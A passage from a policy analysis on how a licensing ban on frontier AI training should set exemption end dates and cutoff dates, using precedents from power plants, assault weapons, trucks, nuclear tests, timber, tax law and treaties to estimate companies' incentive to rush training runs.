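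The owners had good reason to keep their old plants running, since a new plant would need expensive pollution controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement, and utilities and regulators argued for decades over what was routine. Wisconsin Electric, for example, wanted to replace major components at a plant whose five units dated from 1935 to 1950, to keep them running until 2010. A federal appeals court agreed with the EPA in 1990 that this was not routine. In 2003 the EPA itself tried to exempt replacements costing up to 20% of a unit's value, but another court struck the rule down.

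Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that regulating new plants more strictly had raised the average age of equipment by about three years, but that this ageing had no statistically significant effect on emissions. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, found that permit rules discouraged owners of industrial plants in New York State from modifying old plants but did little to hasten their closure.

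Stricter enforcement did not solve this. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that it reduced investment at vulnerable coal plants and had no discernible effect on emissions. In the same year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that generating units in service by 1978, and so at least 32 years old in 2010, produced 45% of that year's fossil-fuel electricity but 75% of the sector's sulphur dioxide.

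These studies support only a modest claim about plant lifetimes, because fuel prices and demand also affect when a plant closes. But a rule that ends an exemption when the owner makes modifications would probably work even less well for AI models. A boiler eventually needs new parts, and replacing them puts the plant's exemption at risk. Model weights never wear out, and the owner can improve the harness without changing them.

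### Choosing an end date

In the earlier example, a protected model was worth $8 billion more to its owner than an unprotected one. Suppose that value arrives evenly over two years, at $1 billion a quarter. Ending the exemption after one year would halve its value to $4 billion. If the law lets the owner serve the full volume in the first quarter, then 75%, 50%, 25% and nothing in the following quarters, the exemption is worth $2.5 billion, assuming prices stay constant. With a one-in-four chance of a ban, this phase-down reduces the most the owner should spend on hurrying from $2 billion to about $0.6 billion.

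The five main designs differ in where the pressure for an extension would come from and in what they give the incumbent, meaning the owner of a protected model:

| Protection ends | Pressure to extend it | Advantage for incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Intense shortly before the date | Full until then, and limited in time |
| Through a declining allowance | Spread over many smaller cuts | Shrinks, unless scarcity raises prices |
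| On modification | Moves to the meaning of "modification" | Possibly permanent |
| When a licensed substitute exists | Moves to what counts as a substitute | Lasts as long as the licensee is slow |
| Unless the authority renews it after evaluation | Returns at each renewal | Uncertain, but favours owners with experienced staff |

A fixed date is the easiest rule to understand and enforce. But owners and customers may all ask for more time at once, and legislators may agree, as the EU's late postponement of its high-risk rules shows. Customers who have done nothing to prepare make the most convincing case for an extension, so the law should require owners to warn customers and help them move well before the date.

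A declining allowance makes customers start moving earlier, so few are left to object by the last cut. It needs a unit that owners cannot easily get more work from. Chip-hours are easy to measure, but better software can reduce the number a task needs. On puzzles that Astra solved in both harnesses, the better harness used 49% fewer tokens. An owner with a similar improvement could lose half its allowance and still do nearly the same work. Scarcity may also let the owner charge more. When Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, it finally brought old plants under a national limit, but it gave them most of the emission allowances free, while new plants generally had to buy theirs.

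Waiting for a substitute before withdrawing old models protects customers best. American regulators did this with asthma inhalers that used CFCs, ending sales of the most common type at the end of 2008, after CFC-free versions had become available. Many patients then paid more because the replacements were under patent. If a joint project were the only licensee, it could charge whatever governments allowed, or never offer a public model, in which case the old models would stay available. An old model's owner could also dispute whether the new one was as good, since scores can depend on the harness, as Astra's do by 37 points.

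Renewal after evaluation is the only one of these designs that depends on how dangerous a model is, rather than on time or paperwork. The return of Fable and Mythos suggests that a government can test a repaired model and reach a decision in under three weeks, at least when it is dealing with one company and the case has intense political attention. An authority with dozens of models to evaluate might fall far behind, and if models stayed exempt until it decided, it could extend the exemption indefinitely by not acting.

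For most models, the best compromise seems to be a one-year limit with a declining allowance. The weights would be frozen, and the authority could end protection sooner if a model failed an evaluation. The limit would still hurt customers who depend on a model with no substitute. The authority could give those customers more time case by case, without letting the owner take on new ones.

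## Evidence that announced restrictions cause a rush

The $2 billion that a company might spend to get a model protected in time is a calculation, and no one has observed such spending. Economic theory explains when people who expect an exemption will invest too much. Earlier deadlines for guns, trucks, timber and nuclear tests show how often people overinvested and by how much.

### What expected relief does to investment

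The law professor Kaplow (1986) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk. Investors can weigh it in advance and insure against it, so he thought it usually more efficient for governments to give no relief to those who lose from a change. Adler writes in *Legal Transitions* that this overturned the conventional wisdom of the time.

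Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, uses floods to explain the reasoning. If a government compensates owners for flood damage, they build too much on low ground, because they keep the profits from dry years while taxpayers bear part of the losses. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects relief if its product is banned will produce too much of it. Without relief, the manufacturer invests less when the product is more likely to prove harmful, which is what society should want.

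Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, the model would earn $1.3 billion, and there is a one-in-four chance of a ban that would make an unprotected model worthless. Without protection, the company expects to earn $975 million, so it doesn't start. If the law would protect the model, the company earns $1.3 billion either way and goes ahead. Kaplow notes that grandfathering can turn a loss into a gain, because a ban shuts out new competitors. If that doubled the model's earnings under a ban, the company would expect to earn $1.625 billion, and would have more reason to train than if no ban were possible.

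For a given amount of relief, he prefers cash compensation to grandfathering, and grandfathering to delay, because compensated producers stop, while grandfathered producers continue and delay also lets newcomers start. Combining delay with grandfathering lets an especially large amount of activity escape the rule, since newcomers can rush to start before it takes effect and then keep their exemption. A licensing ban that protected every run begun by its effective date would combine the two in this way.

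The argument assumes that the government bans the right things. If it bans something harmless, discouraging investment beforehand is a loss, though it still avoids some waste on equipment that the ban will make useless. Kaplow has also softened his tone. He blames some misreadings of the 1986 article on his own "excessive exuberance", and presents his later article as a framework rather than a case against relief in every situation.

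### When an exemption is worth having

Shavell's (2008) *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* defends some exemptions on grounds of cost. In one example, a factory's safety device leaves a 7% risk of a $700,000 accident. A new $20,000 device would cut the risk to 5%, preventing only $14,000 of expected harm, so the factory should keep the old one, even though a new factory should install the better device. If the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, replacement would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, so the old factory should switch too.

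This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. A company can change how often it inspects a tank, or how fast its drivers go, without wasting an earlier investment, so Shavell sees no reason to exempt existing practices of this kind. He would also put a time limit on exemptions for old power plants, because the plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve.

Shavell disagrees with Kaplow about whether an expected exemption distorts behaviour. He accepts Kaplow's criticism where companies pay for all the harm they cause, since an exemption would then weaken their reason to be careful. But most rules set a standard instead. If regulators already dictate which scrubber a factory must install, the hope of a later exemption cannot change which one it installs. He concedes in a footnote that the hope might still draw more firms into the activity.

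That footnote covers most of the problem for frontier training. No regulator tells a company how large its next run should be, so the company can enlarge it in the hope of protection. A model and a scrubber are both durable, but the scrubber keeps reducing harm while the model might cause it, so Kaplow's argument fits a licensing ban better on this point.

Shavell's comparison of costs is still useful for older models. If withdrawing a well-understood model would cost its users $500 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm, the law should leave it in service. Its owner trained it before anyone expected a ban, so protecting it now does not reward a rush to train, though by Kaplow's reasoning it would lead investors to expect the same treatment next time. The two economists disagree most about runs that companies begin after a ban becomes likely, and the case for protecting those runs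 is weak.

### The green paradox

Sinn (2008) applied a similar idea to oil and coal in *Public policies against global warming*. An owner of an oil field can pump a barrel today and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the owner expects a carbon tax to rise steeply, waiting becomes less attractive, so the owner pumps sooner and warming accelerates. Sinn calls this the green paradox. An owner who fears losing the field altogether, for instance in a revolution, also pumps faster.

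A constant tax on the profit from extraction does not change when owners extract their oil, because it reduces the value of today's oil and tomorrow's in the same proportion. A sales tax also leaves the timing unchanged if its rate grows each year by the owner's discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. Sinn puts that share at about 15% for crude oil in 2006. With a discount rate of 6%, the limit is 0.9% a year, so raising the tax from 20% to 20.2% in one year would bring extraction forward.

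These results come from a model, not from data on oil fields. In *The Green Paradox*, Sinn (2015) still says only that policies to reduce future demand "could backfire".

Computing power also differs from oil because unused chip time is lost, while oil left in the ground can be extracted later. A company can't use next year's chips now, so to train more this year it has to take chips away from customers and other research, or get more of them. A company facing a licensing ban is more like the owner who fears losing the field, because the ban would take away its right to train altogether.

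### Three effects of a deadline

Before a deadline, people may do something earlier that they would have done anyway, do something they would otherwise never have done, or act less carefully because they are in a hurry.

When a permanent ban is announced in advance, training runs that companies move forward to avoid it add to the stock of dangerous models. A company that trains a model in 2027 instead of 2028 has only changed the timing, compared with a world that has no ban. But a surprise ban that stopped the 2028 run would have prevented the model from existing at all.

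### Trucks and nuclear tests moved forward

New US pollution standards applied to heavy diesel engines built from the start of 2007. The EPA had issued them about six years earlier, so truck buyers knew about them in advance. The new engines cost several thousand dollars more, and many operators doubted their reliability. US sales of the heaviest class of truck reached about 284,000 in 2006 and fell to about 151,000 in 2007.

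Part of that fall came from a slowdown in freight and housebuilding rather than from the standards. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that monthly sales jumped in the months before the deadline and slumped by a similar amount afterwards, which suggests that buyers mostly moved up purchases they would have made anyway. The earlier purchases still mattered for air quality, because a heavy truck can stay on the road for well over a decade.

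The nuclear powers also rushed to test before announced deadlines. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada, more than in all of 1957, although some were small safety experiments. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976, and the United States carried out several larger tests in the winter before the limit began.

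The nuclear tests of 1995 and 1996, when countries were negotiating a complete ban, are more mixed evidence. France had stopped testing in 1992. In June 1995 President Chirac announced a last series of up to eight tests, partly to collect data for computer simulations that would replace them. France carried out six and stopped in January 1996. China's pace hardly changed. It tested twice in 1992, once in 1993 and twice in each of the next three years, though critics at the time saw the 1995 and 1996 tests as a rush.

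Few countries were involved and much was kept secret, so nobody can say how many of these tests would have happened later without a deadline. The seven weeks in Nevada are the clearest case, because testing sped up right after the announcement and preparations were already well advanced. The French series shows that a government may also rush to gather knowledge it can use after a ban. AI companies could likewise rush to run large experiments whose results would help them with smaller, lawful models.

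### Guns and timber

The best numbers on extra production come from the American ban on assault weapons, a group of military-style semi-automatic guns. The ban took effect on 13 September 1994 and permanently exempted guns made before then. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) compared production of five groups of these guns with the average for 1989 to 1993. It also tracked advertised prices, and used cheap pistols unaffected by the ban as a comparison.

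| Guns | Average yearly production, 1989–93 | Production in 1994 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-15 type rifles | 38,511 | 66,042 | 1.7 |
| Intratec pistols | 33,578 | 102,682 | 3.1 |
| SWD and MAC guns | 10,508 | 14,380 | 1.4 |
| AA Arms guns | 6,561 | 17,280 | 2.6 |
| Calico guns | 1,979 | 3,194 | 1.6 |
| All five groups | 91,137 | 203,578 | 2.2 |
| Lorcin and Davis pistols (not banned) | 282,603 | 184,139 | 0.7 |

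Manufacturers made about 112,000 more of these guns than in an average year, while production of the comparison pistols fell by 35%, so a general boom in gun sales cannot easily explain the increase. Prices support the same conclusion. AR-15 type rifles at least doubled in price in the year before the ban, as dealers and collectors bet that they would become rare, while the price of the comparison pistols stayed almost the same.

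The speculators' bet on scarcity failed, partly because their own purchases had encouraged manufacturers to produce more. Within months of the ban, AR-15 prices were back near their 1992 level. Roth and Koper attribute this to overproduction before the ban and to new legal versions, which manufacturers could create by changing a few features.

The production figures have several weaknesses. They are annual, so they include the last three and a half months of 1994, and they count some legal substitutes along with the banned models. They also stop in 1994, so Roth and Koper could not tell whether a slump followed, as it did with trucks. The fall in prices suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the production was surplus.

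The extra guns did not immediately reach criminals. Police requests to trace assault weapons fell by 20% in 1995, compared with 11% for all guns, probably because dealers and collectors were holding the stock. Police trace only some of the guns they seize, so this evidence is rough. The owner of a protected AI model would want to use it from the first day rather than store it.

A restriction can have a similar effect without a fixed date. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered American bird, nests in old pines, and a landowner whose trees it occupies may lose the right to fell them. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners were more likely to fell a plot the closer it was to known woodpeckers, and they felled the trees younger, giving up some growth to avoid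 the risk of a restriction.

Plots near woodpeckers may differ from others in ways the data do not capture, and the study covers only one state. But a second study, Zhang (2004), found that landowners were about 25% more likely to fell trees when they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile. The owners grew pines to sell, so they would have felled most of these trees later anyway, but felling them early deprived the birds of habitat that would otherwise have developed on the plots and been protected by law.

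### Less care under time pressure

None of these studies measured whether people worked less carefully before the deadline. The best evidence on haste comes from drug regulation, where the regulator faces the deadline. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for deciding on new medicines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the two months before the target date were more likely than others to later be withdrawn from the market or have other serious safety problems. The agency disputed some of the data. The drugs approved just before the deadline may also have been difficult cases that took longer to review, although the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline as well as those approved long before it.

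This is only indirect evidence about AI companies, but haste is probably the most important effect on them. If a law had protected only runs begun by 31 December 2026, Anthropic would have lost the exemption by postponing its next pretraining run to January over safety concerns. A company facing such a deadline would feel pressure to start on time and deal with the safety problem later.

Testing can suffer as well, particularly if the law protects only released models. A few days of skipped tests would not show up in production or sales figures, so researchers could easily miss the harm a deadline had done.

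### Deadlines that caused little rush

Congress passed limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants in November 1990, and the first ones applied in 1995. By Sinn's reasoning, owners of high-sulphur coal should have tried to sell more of it before then. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested this with data on coal delivered to American power plants. Coal prices clearly fell, and plants may have burned somewhat more coal, but the researchers found no sign that plants switched to dirtier coal. They conclude that market conditions and existing regulations prevented a green paradox.

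The fall in prices suggests that coal owners wanted to sell early, but power plants had little reason to buy more. A plant burns roughly as much coal as it needs to meet demand for electricity, and long contracts and local pollution limits restricted which coal it could use. Burning dirty coal in 1993 also did not give a plant the right to burn it in 1996, whereas a gun made before the deadline stayed legal permanently.

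Truck buyers offer an even closer comparison, because they faced another deadline three years after the first. Stricter nitrogen oxide standards took effect in 2010, and buyers again knew years ahead that engines would cost more. Yet sales of the heaviest trucks fell from about 133,000 in 2008 to about 95,000 in 2009. The recession had left operators with idle trucks and little credit, so few wanted another vehicle at any price. Some may still have bought early, but there was no visible surge.

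The EU's cutoff date for general-purpose models fits this pattern. It also produced no obvious rush, and companies could have released models early but would have gained little by doing so.

### When a rush is large

| Case | Could people act quickly? | Did early action keep its value? | What became scarce or expensive? | Size of the rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons, 1994 | Yes | Yes, permanently | Banned models | Production at 2.2 times the average |
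| Trucks, 2007 | Yes | Yes, for the life of the truck | Cheaper, familiar engines | Large, then a similar slump |
| Trucks, 2010 | Yes, with factories half idle | Yes, but few buyers needed trucks | Cheaper engines | None visible in annual sales |
| Timber near woodpeckers | Yes, once the trees were saleable | Yes, as money from the sale | The right to fell | More and earlier felling |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Yes, at a prepared site | Yes, as data | The chance to test | 37 tests in seven weeks |
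| Coal before 1995 | Only within electricity demand | No | Nothing for the buyer | Little or none |

In every case with a clear rush, people could act within weeks or months, and they kept something valuable after the restriction applied. The gun factories had enough spare capacity to more than double their output. Scarcity made what people kept more valuable, though they can badly misjudge that value, as the gun speculators did. The two truck deadlines show that capacity and a lasting exemption are not enough to cause a rush if nobody wants the product.

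People must also believe the restriction will start when expected. Eisenhower's suspension was ten weeks away and under his own control, and gun buyers could follow a bill through Congress. When the date is uncertain, as with the woodpecker rules, people may still act early, but the effect is spread over years and hard to see.

The six cases compared here probably overstate how common large rushes are, because researchers write fewer papers about deadlines that passed without incident.

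### Which conditions hold for frontier training

A licensing ban would create more scarcity than there was in any of these cases. Gunmakers soon sold legal versions of the banned guns, and truck makers sold cleaner trucks, but an unlicensed AI company could not train a legal substitute of similar ability. Still, five to ten companies might each hold a protected model, and competition among them could lower prices, as overproduction did for the guns. Foreign models outside the ban would lower prices further.

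A protected model would also keep its value longer than models do today, because a ban would slow the arrival of better ones. Only a short sunset would remove much of this value.

Training is fast enough for a rush, at least for companies that have already prepared a run. Run A takes 87 days, so if a ban took effect six months after passage, such a company could complete two runs of that length in succession. A company without a tested design and a cleaned dataset would need longer, and could more easily add reinforcement learning to a model it already has.

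Spare capacity is the condition least likely to hold. Idle chips are expensive, so companies try to keep them busy, and a new data centre takes far longer to build than most transition periods would last. If every company wanted more chips at once, prices would rise much more than supply. In a rush, companies would mainly move chips from serving customers and running smaller experiments to large training runs.

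That could still be a big shift. At $2 per chip-hour, Run A's compute costs about $420 million. A company willing to spend an extra $2 billion to have the model ready in time could pay more than $11 per chip-hour, nearly six times as much. At that price, chip owners would have reason to turn away many ordinary customers for three months.

Frontier companies already train quickly because they compete with each other, which leaves less room for a ban to speed them up, but the pauses and postponements of 2026 show that they sometimes hold back. They also choose how to divide their chips between training and other work, and how long to test before release. A valuable exemption would affect all of these decisions, even if the total amount of computing power stayed the same.

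No licensing ban is close to passing at the end of 2026, so companies do not yet believe in a start date and have little reason to reorganise their training around one. That could change quickly, because protection could add so much to a model's value. If a protected model is worth $8 billion more than an unprotected one, even a 2% chance of a ban makes it worth $160 million to have the model ready, which is more than a third of the computing cost of Run A.

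## Choosing the cutoff date to limit racing

A company gains from rushing only if it can still get a training run or model grandfathered, so the cutoff date largely determines which companies will rush. Suppose several governments announce a licensing ban on 1 March, sign a treaty on 1 June and enact it in national law on 1 September. The ban takes effect on 1 December, and a grace period runs until the following 1 March. Legislators could use any of these dates as the cutoff, or one before the announcement, such as 1 January. For a purely American law, signing and enactment normally happen on the same day, because a bill becomes law when the president signs it.

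The table assumes a run qualifies if it has begun by the cutoff date. The second column shows how much training Run A's 100,000-chip cluster could do between the announcement and the cutoff.

| Cutoff date | Training after the announcement | Who can still act, and how | Main fairness objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal (1 January) | None | Nobody, except by falsifying records or lobbying for a later date | Companies lose work they began without any warning |
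| Announcement (1 March) | None | Companies that hear of the plan early can start runs | Companies must take seriously a plan that may never become law |
| Signature (1 June) | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Companies with a tested design can start and finish a run like Run A | The date favours companies that happen to have a design ready |
| Enactment (1 September) | 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same companies can finish two such runs, and others have time to prepare one | Companies that held back do worse than those that ignored the announcement |
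| Effective date (1 December) | 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Almost any company that can afford the chips, including some that had planned no run | The same, and the public faces more new models |
| End of the grace period (1 March) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | The same companies, using any chips delivered in the meantime | Companies that stopped on time watch others start runs during the ban |

An early cutoff hurts companies that began training in good faith. If the cutoff is late, companies that believed the announcement and waited must compete with models that others trained in the meantime.

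A grace period doesn't have to change the cutoff date. Legislators could protect only runs that began before the announcement and still give every company three months after the effective date to move customers, redeploy chips and seal checkpoints. The grace period encourages a rush only if runs started during it also qualify for protection.

### How much training fits into a notice period

Run A's cluster performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so with 90 days' notice it could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to start and finish Run A.

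The largest sites are now much bigger. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centres, projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026. This measure compares peak performance, and the speed assumed for each of Run A's chips, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, is roughly 40% of an H100's peak in the number format common in training. At that rate, the two clusters compare as follows:

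| | 100,000 chips | 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Training per day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 2.6 days |
| Time to complete Run A | 87 days | 8 days |
| Training in 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The last figure is nearly seven times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. The figure is an upper limit, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a single run may not use a whole site. Colossus 2 has several users, and its owner would have to clear their work off the chips first. But even a fifth of the site could complete Run A in about 39 days. Amazon operates a site for Anthropic at New Carlisle that has even more power. In November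 the same ranking put that site first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at 946.

A fixed notice period also allows more training the longer a bill takes to pass. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues and a bill takes 14 months to pass, 90 days' notice will allow four times as much training at the largest site as it would have when the sponsors wrote the bill. Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which could complete Run A in 56 hours. By then, a prepared company could finish such a run even if only a long weekend separated the announcement from the cutoff.

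### When hurrying pays

A developer that cares only about profit should hurry if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the ban takes effect and protection holds, V is the extra value of a protected model over an unprotected one, and C is the cost of haste. C includes more expensive chips, customers turned away and mistakes that the company itself pays for. It does not include harm to other people, which is one reason why the company's choice can differ from the one that would be best for society.

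In the earlier example, p was one in four and V was $8 billion, so the company could spend up to $2 billion on hurrying its run. There, the run was certain to be protected if the ban passed. If the company instead sees an even chance that the regulator will reject the hurried run as a sham, p falls to one in eight and the limit falls to $1 billion. If hurrying costs $600 million, the company should still do it whenever p exceeds 7.5%.

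A licensing ban raises V because it stops rivals from making better models. Suppose a new model normally earns $1 billion in its first quarter, then $750 million, $500 million and $250 million as competitors overtake it, for a total of $2.5 billion. Protection would be worth that much if the law withdrew unprotected models but let everyone train new ones. If the law also banned training, the model might instead earn $1 billion in each of eight quarters. That gives the $8 billion, of which $5.5 billion comes from the halt to competition.

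A company gains less from protection if other models are protected too, so it also benefits when its rivals fail to qualify. Once its own training run has begun, it has a reason to lobby for a cutoff date just after the run's start. Legislators should be suspicious when a leading developer recommends a particular date.

Setting the cutoff date in the past reduces p. A run that began in April cannot qualify under a January cutoff, however much the company spends, so rushing helps only if legislators later move the date. If the company puts that chance at 5%, p falls from 25% to 1.25%, and it should spend no more than $100 million on rushing. That is still about a quarter of Run A's computing cost, so companies need to believe that the date is unlikely to move.

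A compute cap reduces V by making the protected model less capable. If the capped model were worth $6 billion more than an unprotected one instead of $8 billion, the limit on spending would fall to $1.5 billion. But the cap also reduces C, because a smaller run needs fewer chip-hours. The cap suggested earlier has a further problem if the cutoff date is in the future. It allows a total of up to twice the computation done by that date, so each operation completed before the cutoff allows the company to do one more afterwards. If the date is in the past, the company can't increase its allowance this way.

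A short sunset also reduces V. The one-year phase-down described earlier cut V to $2.5 billion and the spending limit to about $0.6 billion. A sunset after one quarter would cut them to $1 billion and $250 million. If legislators combined the one-year phase-down with a past cutoff date that had a 5% chance of being moved, the limit would be about $31 million. A company would be unlikely to reorganise its training for that amount, but it might well hire lobbyists.

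### Cutoff dates set in the past

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), uses a past cutoff date to limit which countries may have nuclear weapons. Under Article IX, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so a country that read the final text could no longer qualify by rushing to test. An explosion is also harder to fake than a half-finished training run. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the deadline, and China, the last of them, first tested in October 1964.

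The date kept the group of recognised nuclear powers closed, but some countries resented being excluded. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, records that India and Brazil were among 21 countries that abstained in the UN vote on the text. India never joined the treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. France also abstained, although the date favoured it, so exclusion does not explain every abstention. The treaty sets no end date for the five powers' status, and its duty to negotiate disarmament has no deadline. A company excluded by a national licensing ban could not opt out, but its government could refuse to sign the treaty behind the ban.

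The EU's deforestation law set its cutoff date even further before its adoption. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023) covers goods such as cocoa, coffee and palm oil. According to the European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation*, companies may sell these goods in the EU only if they come from land where nobody cleared forest after 31 December 2020. The European Commission proposed the law on 17 November 2021, more than ten months after the cutoff, as European Sources Online records, and it entered into force in June 2023. A farmer who lawfully cleared a plot in the spring of 2021 did so before the law was proposed, but its aim was not new, because governments had promised in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to halt deforestation by 2020.

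Legislators twice postponed the date by which companies must comply, but the cutoff was still 31 December 2020 at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Postponing only the compliance date gives companies more time to prepare without rewarding anyone who clears more forest.

Inspectors can use satellite images to check the state of a forest plot in 2020, but no comparable record exists for model checkpoints. Enforcing a past cutoff for training runs would depend on cloud bills, backups and notices to regulators, such as those the European Commission requested in August 2025. They would have gaps, because nobody would have lodged a checkpoint hash for a law that did not yet exist. But if someone other than the company holds a copy, these records would be more trustworthy than a declaration written after the announcement, because they date from before the company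 had a reason to exaggerate its progress.

British governments use "anti-forestalling" rules to stop taxpayers from acting early to avoid a tax change. On 22 April 2009, the government announced that it would restrict tax relief on pension contributions by people with incomes of £150,000 or more from April 2011. To stop them from rushing to contribute before then, it imposed a charge from the day of the announcement on their contributions above £20,000 a year, but exempted regular payments they were already making. A similar rule for AI could let a company continue training at its usual rate but not increase it. A new government replaced the planned pension restriction before it took effect, but the interim charge had already constrained people's contributions.

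A later British rule shows that people may know about a change long before the official announcement. On 29 July 2024, the government announced that private school fees would be subject to value added tax (VAT) from January 2025, and that parents who paid in advance on or after the day of the announcement would still owe it. But the Labour Party had promised this tax before it won the election on 4 July, so parents who followed politics could have paid before the cutoff. AI companies employ people to follow politics, so they would probably act on a party's promise if protection were valuable enough.

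### What courts have accepted

American courts let Congress change some rules retroactively, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *United States v. Carlton* (1994). In October 1986, Congress created a tax deduction for estates that sold shares to a company's employee stock-ownership plan, but forgot to require that the dead person had owned the shares. That December, Jerry Carlton, who was managing an estate, bought 1.5 million shares and sold them to such a plan two days later. The estate lost $631,000 on the shares but saved $2.5 million in tax. In January 1987 the tax authority announced that it would refuse such claims, and in December 1987 Congress changed the law with effect from October 1986.

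The Supreme Court upheld the change, although Carlton had relied on the law as written and had acted more than three weeks before the first warning. Congress had a legitimate purpose in correcting a mistake that could have cost $7 billion instead of the expected $300 million. It had also acted quickly and reached back only slightly more than a year. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but thought reaching back beyond the year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions. By her standard, a law enacted in the 2027 session could reach back to the start of 2026.

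The limit is less clear today. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* (2026) explains that courts still require a rational purpose, but it is uncertain whether a tax can be unconstitutional solely because it reaches too far back. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a tax on foreign earnings going back 30 years. The Supreme Court heard the case but did not rule on that point. Taxpayers have a stronger argument against a wholly new tax than against a change to an old one, and a company could try to extend that argument to a new licensing system.

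A past cutoff is probably easier to defend than a backdated tax, because the ban would forbid training only from its effective date and the cutoff would just determine who is exempt. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, so a developer could go to prison for continuing Run A after the effective date but not for having started it. Companies might also argue that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation, especially if it transferred a checkpoint to a joint project. *Carlton* does not resolve that claim. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier, though the justices in the majority disagreed about the reason.

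In the EU, companies can invoke the principle of legitimate expectations, which protects people who reasonably relied on existing rules. *Goed Wonen* (2005), a European Court of Justice case, concerned a Dutch law against artificial arrangements that reduced VAT on property. On 31 March 1995, the government announced in a press release that the coming law would apply from 6 p.m. that day. Four weeks later, a housing association made one of these arrangements with a foundation it had just created and reclaimed about 640,000 guilders. Parliament did not receive the text until 23 May, and the law came into force on 29 December.

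The housing association argued that nobody can read every press release or assume that every proposal will become law. The court still ruled that a government may, in exceptional cases, backdate such a law to stop a rush while the law is being passed, if it warned those affected clearly enough for them to understand the consequences. It left the Dutch courts to decide whether the risk of a rush was serious and whether the press release was clear. Sweden, which supported the Dutch government, said that its constitution lets parliament backdate a tax law to the day the government sent parliament a letter announcing the change.

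A cutoff on the announcement date therefore has a good chance of being upheld in both the US and the EU, provided that the announcement states the threshold, the trigger and the date. A cutoff before any warning is easier to defend under *Carlton* than under *Goed Wonen*. The EU's deforestation law has such a cutoff, but it restricts future sales and does not reverse completed transactions. A European licensing ban could rely on the same distinction if it regulated only training and use after the effective date.

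Even a valid cutoff date may not justify stopping a business at short notice. On 2 October 2012, Hungary banned slot machines outside casinos, effective 10 October. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hungarian legislation which prohibits the operation of slot machines outside casinos* (2015), a press release on the resulting case, says a legislature that revokes licences must provide reasonable compensation or enough time to adapt. Hungary's supreme court later accepted that the ban could give rise to damages, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Szabo Kelemen and Partners Successful for Gambling Operators in Claim for Damages*, which relies on the winning lawyers' account.

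AI developers hold no training licences now, so their position is not identical to the one in the case, but they would certainly cite it. A government could respond by giving companies a transitional period to wind down, during which they may serve customers and move staff but not train models. It could also compensate them. Neither measure would require the government to let a company finish its training run.

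### Standstills while governments negotiate

International law already provides a weak standstill. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a country that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty ends if the country makes clear that it does not intend to join. If it has ratified, the duty continues until the treaty enters into force, unless that takes unduly long.

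In the example, this duty begins on 1 June, after companies have had 92 days to train since the announcement. The duty binds governments, not companies, so a government without the domestic power to stop Run A might have to let it finish. It is also unclear what would defeat the purpose of a ban. One more run of a familiar size might weaken the ban without defeating its purpose, whereas a run 100 times larger, whose model made later limits pointless, would be a much clearer breach. A government can also leave easily. The United States signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court in 2000, and told the UN in 2002 that it did not intend to join.

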